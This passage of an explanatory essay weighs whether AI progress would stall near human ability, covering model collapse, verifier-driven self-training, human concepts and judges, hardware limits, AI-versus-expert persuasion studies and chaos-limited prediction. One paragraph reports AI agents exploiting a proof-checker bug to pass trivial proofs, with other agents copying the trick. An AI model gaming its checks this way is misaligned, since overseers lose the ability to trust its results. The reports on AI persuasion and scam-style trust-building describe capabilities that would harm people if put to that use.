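The experiments were small, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories. Image models still got slowly worse when data accumulated. But the result fits *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), which attributes collapse mainly to the gradual loss of information about the real data. Developers who keep those data can avoid most of the damage, but nothing in these experiments suggests that a model could become much better than its source by training on its own output.

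### Zenil's impossibility result

Hector Zenil (2026), a researcher at King's College London, turned model collapse into a general argument against runaway self-improvement in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*. In his notation, P is the distribution of real data and Q_t is the distribution of text that model number t produces. The next model trains on the mixture

α_t P + (1 − α_t) Q_t

where α_t is the share of real data. Zenil argues that an AI improving itself without people would have to let α_t approach zero, and he derives two consequences. Finite samples reduce the variety of the text, as they do with the die. The model also drifts away from the truth. If m_t is the average of some feature of the model's text and m* is the true average, then

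m_(t+1) = (1 − α_t) m_t + α_t m* + noise

As long as α_t stays above zero, the term with m* pulls the model back toward m*. If a tenth of the data is real in every round, the variance of the error levels off at about five times the variance of one round's noise. If none of the data is real, the variance grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

Zenil also cites the data-processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. It implies that a model trained only on its predecessor's output cannot contain more information about the world than the predecessor did.

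His proofs assume that each model copies the latest model's text without selecting from it, and that older synthetic text is no longer used. The results depend heavily on these assumptions. In the accumulation experiments, real data make up only one part in n at round n, so their share also shrinks towards zero, but the error stays bounded because the old data remain in the collection. The theorem about information is true, but it limits learning less than it seems to. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, so working out that move adds no information in the technical sense, yet most of what a chess player has to learn is of this kind.

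In a revised version of the paper, Zenil confines his mathematical claims to the loops his equations describe. He accepts that a model can improve if it runs its code against a trusted benchmark, submits its proofs to a sound proof checker, takes measurements from the world or plays a game with fixed rules. An autonomous AI might become better than people at gathering such evidence. He still denies that generating text and retraining on it is enough for self-improvement. He is right, but that does not set a limit at the human level. A loop without outside evidence degrades from wherever it starts, whether that is below human ability or far above it, and outside evidence can prevent this.

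### How a checker changes the result

If a model solves a certain type of problem on one attempt in ten, a successor trained on all its attempts learns to be right one time in ten. But developers can let the model try each problem fifty times. If the attempts are independent, it has a 99.5 per cent chance of finding at least one correct solution, and a reliable checker can discard the failures. The successor then trains only on correct solutions, so it solves such problems more often and can start on harder ones. It improves because the checker identifies which attempts are right, information that the model's text lacked.

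AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, took this approach to its extreme by learning chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without any human games, starting from random moves. A neural network suggested moves and estimated the chances of winning, and a search explored where those moves might lead. The search usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion. DeepMind repeatedly trained the network to predict the search's choice and the result of the game, which improved the next search. AlphaZero generated all its own training data and still became stronger than any human player, so training on self-generated data does not always stop at the human level. However, the rules of these games determine who has won, and a computer can simulate the games perfectly, which is true of few other human activities.

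Where developers have no reliable checker, they can have the model judge its own answers. This sometimes works, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Solving a sudoku may take half an hour, while checking a completed grid takes a minute or two. In 2024 Yuda Song and colleagues measured this gap between generating and verifying. They had models score their own answers, kept the answers with high scores and calculated how much the average quality rose. On many tasks the gap grew with the computing power used in the model's original training. On factual questions there was almost no gap, since a model that lacks the date of a treaty cannot check its guess. When the researchers repeated the procedure, the gains stopped after a few rounds.

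*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, similarly concludes that self-training works for code and mathematics, where programs can check the answers, and deteriorates elsewhere. It ranks formal proof checkers as the strongest source of feedback and a model's opinion of its own work as the weakest. In one study it cites, nine models revised their translations of literary works, and the revisions improved fluency more than faithfulness to the original meaning.

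*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) suggests a deeper reason why such loops stall. The mathematician John von Neumann thought that machines below a critical level of complexity could build only machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it could build more complex ones. The paper proposes a similar threshold for self-improving AI, which a system would cross once it could simulate and evaluate its own workings, and finds no evidence that current models can do so completely. But human researchers have improved AI enormously without simulating their own brains. An AI doing research could likewise study the next model from the outside, through its code and test results, so progress may not have to wait for full introspection.

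### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked. The model attempts a problem many times, and the training makes whatever led to correct answers more likely. Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that this mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do. They compared models before and after the training, gave them many attempts at each problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test with 128 attempts per problem, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems before the training than after it.

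This can happen because a model that usually fails to solve a problem in one attempt may still solve it given many. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training may raise that 1 per cent to 50 per cent on many problems while making the model stop using unusual approaches that occasionally worked on others.

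Two replies appeared the same year. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer, more than 2,000 steps, and on a wider range of tasks. It then solved some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt. Xumeng Wen and colleagues objected that a model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. When they counted only answers reached by sound reasoning, the trained models did better than the originals, even when both were given many attempts.

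AlphaZero shows that reinforcement learning can create abilities that were absent at the start. It began by moving at random, and a program that does so has practically no chance of playing like a champion. The dispute is about whether the usual training for language models goes far enough to do the same. Even if Yue and colleagues are right about that training, reliability is very valuable for long tasks. If each step of a twenty-step task has a 90 per cent chance of working, the whole task succeeds 12 per cent of the time. Raising the chance for each step to 99 per cent raises the success rate to 82 per cent. A model that has become more reliable can attempt longer problems, and its solutions can be used to train the next model.

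### Dependence on human concepts

A checker can select among ideas but does not produce them, so models may or may not be able to get beyond the concepts they took from people. Genewein and colleagues call this possible limit the abstraction barrier and credit the hypothesis to their co-author Alexander Lerchner.

According to *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), Lerchner argues that the physical facts about a machine do not determine what its states stand for, so someone, whom he calls a mapmaker, has to interpret them. He concludes that a computer can manipulate symbols, but that only an agent with experiences can connect them to the world and form new ones. Genewein and colleagues illustrate the worry that machines cannot form new concepts by imagining a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but only on science from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such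 a model could reason its way to general relativity without concepts such as universal gravitation.

*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) makes a related case that does not depend on Lerchner's view of computation. It argues that open-ended intelligence needs to invent new concepts as well as combine existing ones. On this view, a model could write endless new theorems, programs and stories using only the concepts it inherited.

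The thought experiment shows less than it seems to, because no person could have arrived at general relativity just by thinking about seventeenth-century science books either. People got there after more than two centuries of new mathematics, instruments and measurements. A fair comparison would let the machine do experiments too. Lerchner's theory of computation also does not settle whether learning from people stops machines near the human level. A program might find a new variable that better predicts the results of experiments, even if only people can say what the variable means. People gave AlphaZero the board and the rules, but it learned for itself which positions were good.

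Programs have also made discoveries in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues cite FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes programs and an automatic test selects among them. These systems have found new mathematical constructions and faster ways to multiply matrices. Someone who believes in the barrier could reply that none of this required a concept as new as calculus was in Newton's day, and so far that is hard to refute.

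If the barrier exists, Genewein and colleagues expect that AI would have to form concepts from raw observations and test them against the physical world. Chemical reactions take as long for a machine as for a person, so the growth of intelligence might slow to the pace of experimental science. Growth would stop only if machines could not form such concepts however many experiments they ran, and Lerchner's argument about meaning gives little reason to think they couldn't. Even then, the limit would apply to individual systems and not necessarily to large groups of them.

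### Dependence on human judges

People also decide what counts as a good answer. In a common method, they compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The main model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This works while people can recognise the better answer. When the work is too hard for them to follow, they may prefer whichever answer looks more convincing, and further training could make the model more persuasive without making it more accurate.

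Training on people's judgments could limit a model to work that people can recognise as good, but that work can be far better than what they can produce themselves. Mathematicians regularly check proofs that they could not have found, and a patient can tell that the pain has gone without knowing any medicine. People who judge novels by how much they enjoy them could recognise a novel better than any that a person has written. But nobody today can check a detailed plan for preventing wars in the next century, so a model trained on people's opinions of such plans would learn mainly what sounds plausible.

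Genewein and colleagues describe a broader evaluation problem. Developers need tests that measure general intelligence, work beyond the human level and give frequent feedback, but nobody yet knows how to make them. AI systems quickly reach top scores on existing tests, and strong systems can also exploit mistakes in a test. In one case study they describe, a group of AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and many others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. Formal proof is the most reliable test available, but developers still have to worry about bugs in the software that checks the proofs.

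Developers can reduce the dependence on human judges in several ways. AI systems can compete against each other or set each other problems. People can divide a large task into parts small enough to check. Developers can also use scientific progress as the test, though Genewein and colleagues warn that evaluation would be slow because results would arrive rarely. Where ideas can eventually be tested against real outcomes, a shortage of competent judges delays improvement but does not end it. Choosing what to test is the harder problem. Chen and colleagues point out that better checkers do not help with this, because they can only grade work on a question that somebody has already chosen.

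### Mathematics and open-ended research

Recent results differ sharply depending on how easy the work is to check. FrontierMath, from Epoch AI, is a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems whose answers a program can verify. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest set, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. In September 2026 the technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version. Mathematicians wrote these problems and already had the answers, so the score does not prove that the model can go beyond them, though it puts the model far above a median person, who could not even start on such problems.

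Other results concern questions nobody had answered. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-generated proof that a solution to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in a finite time. They also mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI's systems produced in a single batch, many with proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check every step. Some of the other claims on their list are less secure, such as the attempted refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about how hard certain computing problems are, which they describe only as candidates. Even so, the formally checked results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model trained on human mathematics can only repeat it.

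AI has done less well at open-ended research. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues published two case studies in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished AI papers. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. METR's staff were also unimpressed by the evaluations that models designed for them. But newer Claude models did better than older ones in Anthropic's comparisons with human researchers, so the models' research judgement does not seem fixed at its present level.

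Two case studies are very little evidence, and the judges had already answered the same questions themselves, which may have made them harder to please. More importantly, failing to match experts doesn't show that there is a ceiling at their level. If dependence on people caused such a ceiling, AI research agents would catch up with good human researchers and then stay there while models improved at other things. These agents had not caught up, so we can't tell from their failure whether there is a ceiling or the skill is just developing more slowly.

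Machines could plausibly still stop near the human level at work that only human opinion can assess, where no later outcome can correct that opinion. Examples include some philosophical questions and decisions whose effects nobody can separate from those of other events. Machines have already surpassed the best human players at board games and nearly everyone at mathematics with checkable answers. AI research includes both work that a program can check and choices of direction that take years to judge. AI systems could therefore become far better than people at the checkable work while improving much more slowly at choosing what to work on.

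## How much room there is above human ability

How far machines could outdo people, even at easily checked work, depends on how much room there is above the best human performance. Several writers have argued there is less room than it seems. Some think human minds already belong to the most powerful kind there can be. Others think intelligence cannot outgrow its surroundings, or that evolution has made the brain about as efficient as physics allows. A separate argument is that people already do some tasks nearly as well as anything could.

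### Universal minds

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", meaning that a person could understand anything any mind could, given enough time and somewhere to keep notes. In his view, a machine might think faster and remember more, but it could never have ideas that were permanently beyond us in the way that algebra is beyond a chimpanzee.

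In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman compare humans to universal computers, which can run any program that any other computer can run. A laptop with enough memory is universal, whereas a simple pocket calculator can do only the sums its makers built into it. They point out that even very simple parts can make up a universal machine. In a cellular automaton, each cell of a grid follows a short rule that depends only on its neighbours, yet a large enough grid can compute whatever a supercomputer can. Once the system is universal, its limit is the resources of the whole grid rather than the complexity of one cell. They think that humans crossed a similar threshold, after which language, printing and the internet let many limited brains achieve together what none could alone. In their view, Newton got further than Archimedes because he lived later and had more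 to build on. They doubt that AI would cross a second threshold and be to people what people are to animals.

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, weighs whether a mind can be universal, meaning able to go on improving itself without limit. Every animal that we know of stops learning at some level, and so did the early programs that tried to improve themselves. AM and Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s and 1980s, discovered interesting ideas for a while and then stalled. A more general reason for doubt is that a fast learner needs strong assumptions about what it will find, and those assumptions stop it from learning other things. Hall finds the best reply in the history of science, where individual scientists get stuck in their assumptions but the scientific community eventually replaces them, and there seems to be no upper limit to what the community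 can learn. He concludes that machines will differ from us "quantitatively and not qualitatively".

A few centuries of science cannot prove that human understanding has no limit, and Deutsch may overestimate how much notes can extend it. People can keep only a handful of things in mind at once. Someone can check every line of a long written proof without seeing why the whole proof works, and nobody knows whether every possible explanation can be broken into pieces small enough for us to understand.

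Even if the argument is right, it concerns what a mind could do eventually, and for most purposes the time it takes matters just as much. ENIAC, an American computer from 1945, did about 5,000 additions a second, while a laptop can do 50 billion. With enough memory, ENIAC could have done anything the laptop can, but an hour of the laptop's work would have taken it more than 1,100 years. Similarly, Hall writes that a human-level AI running 1,000 times as fast as a person could take a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. He expected faster hardware to make this possible within ten years of the first human-level AI, which now looks too optimistic. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, so a thousandfold gain would take 17 years. Much of that gain also comes from more chips working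 in parallel, which helps developers run more copies of a system but doesn't necessarily make each copy faster.

Barak and Edelman think that people differ from chimpanzees less in individual intelligence than in how well they pass on knowledge. If so, machines could have another advantage, because digital systems could pass on knowledge far better than people do. A surgeon needs decades of training, and most of that skill is lost when the surgeon retires, but developers can copy an AI system together with everything it has learned. Genewein and colleagues note that identical copies can even share the adjustments they make while learning. If the whole system's resources set the limit, as Barak and Edelman say, developers can raise it by adding more.

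Hall does give one reason progress might stall near the median person. He suspects that the average mind falls just short of universality, since only about one person in a hundred becomes a scientist or engineer. A sped-up AI of average intelligence might then get a lot of work done without improving itself, and only a community of AI systems at the level of research scientists could take off. But on Hall's account, human scientists are already above the threshold, so they could improve the machines until they pass it too.

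### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued against the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay. He claimed that intelligence is always adapted to particular surroundings. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and a brilliant child born ten thousand years ago would never have learned to read. In his view, most of what lets a modern person solve hard problems lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and other people. Improving the brain alone would therefore soon stop helping, just as speeding up the conveyor belt does not by itself raise a factory's output. Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems.

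Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligence, replied that the theorem is irrelevant because most of those possible problems have no pattern. The real world is full of patterns, and a mind that is good at finding them can do well in unfamiliar surroundings. For example, humans have designed spacecraft with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Chollet is more convincing about the importance of surroundings, since hardly anyone could build a radio without books, suppliers and other people's discoveries. But an AI can use the same books and tools, and it can talk to far more people than any one person can. The limit civilisation sets is therefore much higher for such a system than for an individual, and it rises as civilisation advances. Chollet expected self-improvement to produce linear or S-shaped growth. S-shaped growth does level off, but he gives no reason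 to think it would do so near the ability of a single person.

### The brain and the limits of physics

In 2022 Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI and neuroscience, argued in an essay on the forum LessWrong that the brain is already close to the practical limit of energy efficiency. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature uses at least 3 × 10^−21 joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for at most 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2020 that a computer could probably match the brain with about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. The brain therefore seems to use several million times the minimum energy, though one arithmetic operation erases many bits, so the true gap is smaller. Cannell argued that almost no gap remains after counting the energy needed to make signals reliable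 and send them along wires. If he is right, chips that match the brain's efficiency will have little room to improve on it.

Critics replied that ordinary cables and optical fibres use much less energy to carry information than Cannell's formula allows. But even if his figures are correct, they only limit how much a machine can do per joule, and a machine can use far more joules than a brain. The brain already takes about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and its evolution was limited by the size of the birth canal and the food hunter-gatherers could find, neither of which limits engineers building a machine.

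| | Human brain | Electronic hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Power | about 20 watts | up to about a gigawatt in the largest data centres |
| Fastest signals | about 120 metres a second | about 200 million metres a second in optical fibre |
| Switching rate | up to a few hundred times a second | billions of times a second |
| Size | about 1.4 kilograms | as large as a building |

A gigawatt would power 50 million brains. Even if chips needed a thousand times as much energy as a brain for the same work, a gigawatt data centre could do the work of 50,000 brains. Machines could also be much larger than brains because their signals travel faster. A fast nerve signal takes a little over a thousandth of a second to cross the brain, and light in a fibre travels about 250 kilometres in that time.

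More hardware does not guarantee more ability, because how a brain or a program uses its resources also matters. Hall notes that Neanderthals had brains about 10 per cent larger than ours, yet their technology hardly changed for 100,000 years. Barak and Edelman doubt that AI will be much more energy-efficient than people, and they suggest that self-improvement might depend mainly on acquiring more resources. That dependence would make progress slower and more expensive, but it is no reason for progress to stop at the human level.

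The ultimate limits of physics are much further away. Genewein and colleagues list several besides Landauer's principle. Bremermann's limit on the speed of computation is about 10^50 bits a second for each kilogram of matter. The Bekenstein bound, which limits how much information a space of a given size and energy can hold, allows about 10^42 bits in something with the size and mass of a brain. No realistic machine will come near either figure. More ordinary constraints, such as the time it takes to build things and run experiments, are likely to matter first. Genewein and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell from their list of limits whether a superintelligence could, for example, cure ageing.

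They think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least in collectives, for two reasons. First, digital systems have several advantages over brains: faster thinking, faster input and output, larger memory, exact copying and shared experience. All of these grow with computing power, whereas a brain stays the same size. Second, in one mathematical theory of intelligence, an agent's score is its average performance over every task a computer could set, with simpler tasks counting for more. An idealised agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score, and the human level has no special place in the continuous range of scores below it.

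This is good evidence that there is room above us, but we can't infer much from it about the resources needed to get there. No computer can run AIXI, and crude approximations need rapidly increasing computing power for each equal step in intelligence. The advantages may also have drawbacks. Lawrence, who made the earlier argument about prediction, suggests that people form deep, simplified models of the world because they can take in and communicate so little at a time. A machine that can take in a whole library may never need such models and so may not learn to form them. Genewein and colleagues reply that language models trained on human text do seem able to reason with human abstractions, though they are not sure that this is enough.

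### Tasks with a maximum score

Ability and performance on a particular task can have different limits. In noughts and crosses, a careful ten-year-old never loses, and a greater intelligence could do no better against another careful player. Draughts (checkers) has a limit too. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta finished a calculation, begun 18 years earlier, which proved that the game ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Marion Tinsley, the best human player, lost fewer than ten games in more than forty years, so he was already only just below that limit.

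In chess there is much more room. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest rating any person has achieved, 2,882, in 2014, while the best programs now have ratings of around 3,600. If D is the difference between two ratings, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

With a rating difference of about 720, the program should score 98 points in every 100 games against Carlsen at his best. Carlsen would do about as well against a good club player. These figures are approximate, because programs get their ratings from games against each other and hardly ever play people. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that progress naturally stops once machines match humans. A computer first beat the reigning world champion in a match in 1997, and chess programs kept improving for decades afterwards.

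Chess probably has a ceiling too. The top programs draw so many games from the normal starting position that testers start them from unbalanced ones. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, even a superintelligence could not beat a flawless opponent.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect to find "relatively few real-world cognitive tasks" in which AI can "blow past human performance". They think computers beat people at chess because of speed, which they consider irrelevant in most other fields. In many tasks, including forecasting and persuasion, they think that chance limits how well anyone can do and that human performance is "essentially near" that limit.

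Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at persuasion applies only to getting people to act against their own self-interest. They do not count experiments that only ask whether someone believes a claim. They also give little weight to an experiment in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly. They admit that it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as impatience.

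### AI against expert persuaders

Recent experiments suggest that trained people are not near the limit of persuasion in general. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with either a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group talked to an AI about something non-political.

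The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, debaters who had competed at world championships, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The experts could prepare their issues in advance, and the researchers offered cash bonuses of £1,000. The AI persuaders were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to rely on information.

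The AI moved opinions by about 14 points compared with the control group, while the debaters moved them by about 8 and the canvassers by about 7. Some of the debaters then used a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at important moments. They improved, but still fell about 4 points short of the AI.

The AI's main advantage seems to have been volume. It wrote almost 300 words per message in under a second, whereas the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, persuasion depended closely on how many such claims a persuader made, and less closely on how many were accurate. People could hardly tell true claims from false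 ones.

Speed was decisive in a task where Narayanan and Kapoor thought it unimportant. A difference in quantity was enough for the AI to beat experts, without any kind of argument that people could not have invented, which fits the universality argument well. But returns diminished. Tripling the number of claims gained the AI only about 4 points, and there must be some limit to how many a reader can take in.

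In the fourth experiment, participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The difference was 14.7 pence in the November 2026 version of the paper but 10.8 pence in the June version, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026), so it is more certain that the AI did better than how much better it did.

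Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, usually five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 13 points to 2, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a second decision about giving.

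The experiments also leave out much ordinary persuasion. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, so the results may not apply to a friend, doctor or salesperson talking to someone in person. Disabling copy and paste kept AI-written text out of the human messages but also stopped people from using prepared answers. Teams with such simple tools, which Narayanan and Kapoor mention, might have closed some of the gap.

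Above all, the study did not test whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests. People give up nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already excluded small, voluntary sacrifices such as giving away part of a £1 bonus. The study therefore doesn't contradict their prediction as worded. But their reason for it, that trained people are already close to the limit of persuasion, looks much weaker, because AI moved opinions nearly twice as far as champion debaters did.

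People may still resist much more strongly when they have something to lose. Barak and Edelman point out that being far more intelligent than a dog or a small child doesn't help much in getting it to give up a bone or a toy. The nearest evidence comes from research on romance scams, in which criminals befriend people online for weeks before talking them into fraudulent investments. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) had 22 people message two partners for a week, one of whom was secretly an AI. Participants trusted the AI more and complied with its requests 46 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the human partner.

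That difference is large, but the sample is very small, and the experiment covered only the stage at which scammers build trust. Researchers could hardly test the second stage, when scammers take the money, on unsuspecting people. Interviews by Gressel and colleagues with 145 insiders indicate that scam organisations already use language models widely, so the clearest test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction may come from comparing victims' losses to automated and human scams.

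## How chaos limits prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor think chance prevents even the best forecasters from doing much better than trained people already do. Chaos theory offers a more exact version of this idea. A system is chaotic if it follows fixed rules but small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Every forecast starts from slightly inaccurate measurements, and in a chaotic system those errors grow until even a forecaster who knows the rules perfectly can no longer predict what the system will do.

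### The horizon formula

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average rate at which small differences grow in a chaotic system. If a forecast starts with an error δ, then after time t the error is about

δ e^(λt)

for as long as it stays small. Let Δ be the error that makes the forecast useless. The forecast reaches its predictability horizon, T, when δe^(λT) equals Δ. Dividing both sides by δ and taking logarithms gives

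T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

A forecast's length grows only with the logarithm of measurement accuracy, so longer forecasts need far more accurate measurements. Suppose that errors double every day (λ is about 0.69 per day) and that a forecast starts with a hundredth of the error that would make it useless. It lasts 6.6 days. Measurements ten times as accurate add 3.3 days, and another tenfold improvement adds only 3.3 more, however much harder it is to achieve.

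The time scale, 1/λ, varies widely between systems. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) puts it at less than a second for chaotic activity in nerve cells. For the slow churning of the Earth's mantle, which may also be chaotic, it is probably more than 100,000 years. Chaos therefore limits planning only if errors grow quickly compared with the length of the plan.

For AI Impacts, Heninger analysed an idealised game of pinball in which a ball bounces without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gap L between disks is 5 centimetres. If two balls travel side by side, a tiny distance d apart, they hit the curved edge of a disk at slightly different points, where the surface faces directions that differ by an angle of at least d/R. After the bounce, the balls' paths differ by twice that angle, so the balls are at least 2Ld/R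 apart when they reach the next disk. With Heninger's figures, each bounce multiplies the distance between the balls by at least five.

If the initial error is the size of an atom, about 10^−10 metres, twelve bounces multiply it by 5^12, or about 244 million, to 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit the middle of a disk while the other missed it. The horizon formula, with λ equal to ln 5 per bounce, shows that aiming more accurately would help little.

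| Error in the starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 0.1 micrometres | 7.6 |
| 0.1 nanometres (about one atom) | 11.9 |

Each row represents a thousandfold improvement in precision, which buys about four more bounces.

Heninger regards atomic precision as a fundamental limit, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which rules out knowing an object's exact position and speed at the same time. This limit seems too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. By a rough calculation, the principle alone would allow an error about ten million times smaller, enough to predict some 22 bounces, though heat and the atomic roughness of the disks would probably limit prediction to fewer. His argument is still robust, because even an error that much smaller would not quite double the number of predictable bounces.

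### From pinball to superintelligence

Anderson, in H+ Magazine, and later Lawrence argued from the limits of prediction. In Sotala's summary of their argument, the number of possibilities grows so fast as one looks further ahead that extra intelligence soon brings little benefit. Lawrence added that any workable model has to simplify the world, which introduces further errors, and he thought that reducing these takes exponentially more computation. Beyond a certain point, he wrote, things "become too misty to compute any more". However, he expected intelligence to reach its limit far above the human level, so his argument does not support a ceiling near it.

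*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a paper from the FLAIRS conference on AI, comes closer to claiming such a ceiling. It treats intelligence as the ability to predict the future and plan for it, and tests how far better measurement extends a forecast. Its main example is the rule

x_t = x_(t−1)² − 1.9

where x is the position of an object in metres and each step takes a second. If the starting position is wrong by 10^−10 metres, the forecast fails after 49 seconds. Measuring it a million times more precisely extends the forecast to 74 seconds. Even an error of about 10^−35 metres, which the paper takes to be the smallest that physics allows, makes the horizon only about three times as long. In an example with three bodies moving under each other's gravity, the same improvement made it 5.6 times as long.

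The paper also argues that possibilities multiply too fast for a planner to examine them all, even without chaos. Its evidence comes from the chess program Stockfish, which searched for the best move in 100 positions from the middle of a game. Once Stockfish was examining about half a million possible positions, doubling that number changed its choice of move only about 5 per cent of the time. The paper concludes that superintelligent machines might be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning.

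The chess experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion, because it compares a very strong program with slightly stronger versions of itself. Chess programs already far outplay the best people, so diminishing returns to search evidently begin far above human ability. The paper also concedes that small advantages can matter a lot. A player who finds a better move 5 per cent of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70 per cent of games, and a machine that could forecast share prices five seconds further ahead than its rivals could dominate trading.

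Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that knowing the present state of a chaotic system approximately is not enough to predict its future, even approximately. They are responding to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that could calculate the whole future because it knew all the forces of nature and the position of everything in the universe. They conclude that chaos puts a low ceiling on how well any mind that obeys the laws of physics can do some tasks, even with unlimited memory and computing power. They accept that a mind could do much better than people at many other tasks. Even where there is chaos, Heninger thinks extra intelligence still helps, but less.

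### Costly and irreducible uncertainty

Whether chaos stops foresight from improving or only slows it depends on where the errors come from. Forecasters can reduce many errors by installing more instruments, running finer simulations, improving their theories and keeping more decimal places. As long as they can do this, they can keep predicting further ahead. If precision improved tenfold every decade, the prediction horizon would grow by the same amount each decade, without limit. Heninger and Johnson suspect that something like this has happened in weather forecasting, where accuracy seems to have improved linearly while computing power grew exponentially. Lawrence's point about the resources that better models require also describes a slowdown rather than a limit.

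No instrument or calculation can remove the randomness that heat and quantum effects introduce. Once that randomness is the only error left, T has reached its limit, which depends on the system and has nothing to do with human brains. In Heninger's game, a player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict three bounces, about a quarter of the number Heninger considers possible.

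According to the horizon formula, a forecaster could predict as far ahead as desired by making the initial error small enough. For the atmosphere, there may be a limit to how far ahead anyone can predict, however small the initial error.

### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that weather forecasts have a finite horizon however small the initial error is. Small gusts and eddies change much faster than large storms, so a tiny error grows faster than a big one, and no single value of λ describes the whole process. Suppose an error the size of a storm takes a week to disrupt the weather of a whole continent. An error half that size takes half a week to double, one a quarter of that size takes a quarter of a week to double, and so on. The total never exceeds two weeks, even with infinitely many of these stages. Eliminating the errors at the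 first few stages adds days to the forecast, but eliminating those at the tenth adds only about 20 minutes.

The two-week figure is older than Lorenz's argument. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Lorenz's argument is also simplified, and he later acknowledged that his 1969 model left out processes that matter in the real atmosphere.

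More realistic simulations have moved the limit only a little. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that if forecasters cut their initial errors to a tenth, useful forecasts for the middle latitudes would extend to about 15 days. Other researchers have run pairs of nearly identical simulations, detailed enough to represent individual storms. The differences within each pair levelled off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics.

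Heninger and Johnson say today's weather forecasts reach about ten days ahead. If that and the simulations are right, forecasters are already at least halfway to the limit of what is possible, and a superintelligence could add perhaps a week or so. But large organisations make these forecasts with satellites and supercomputers, and a median person looking at the sky is much further from the limit.

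### Weather models that learn from data

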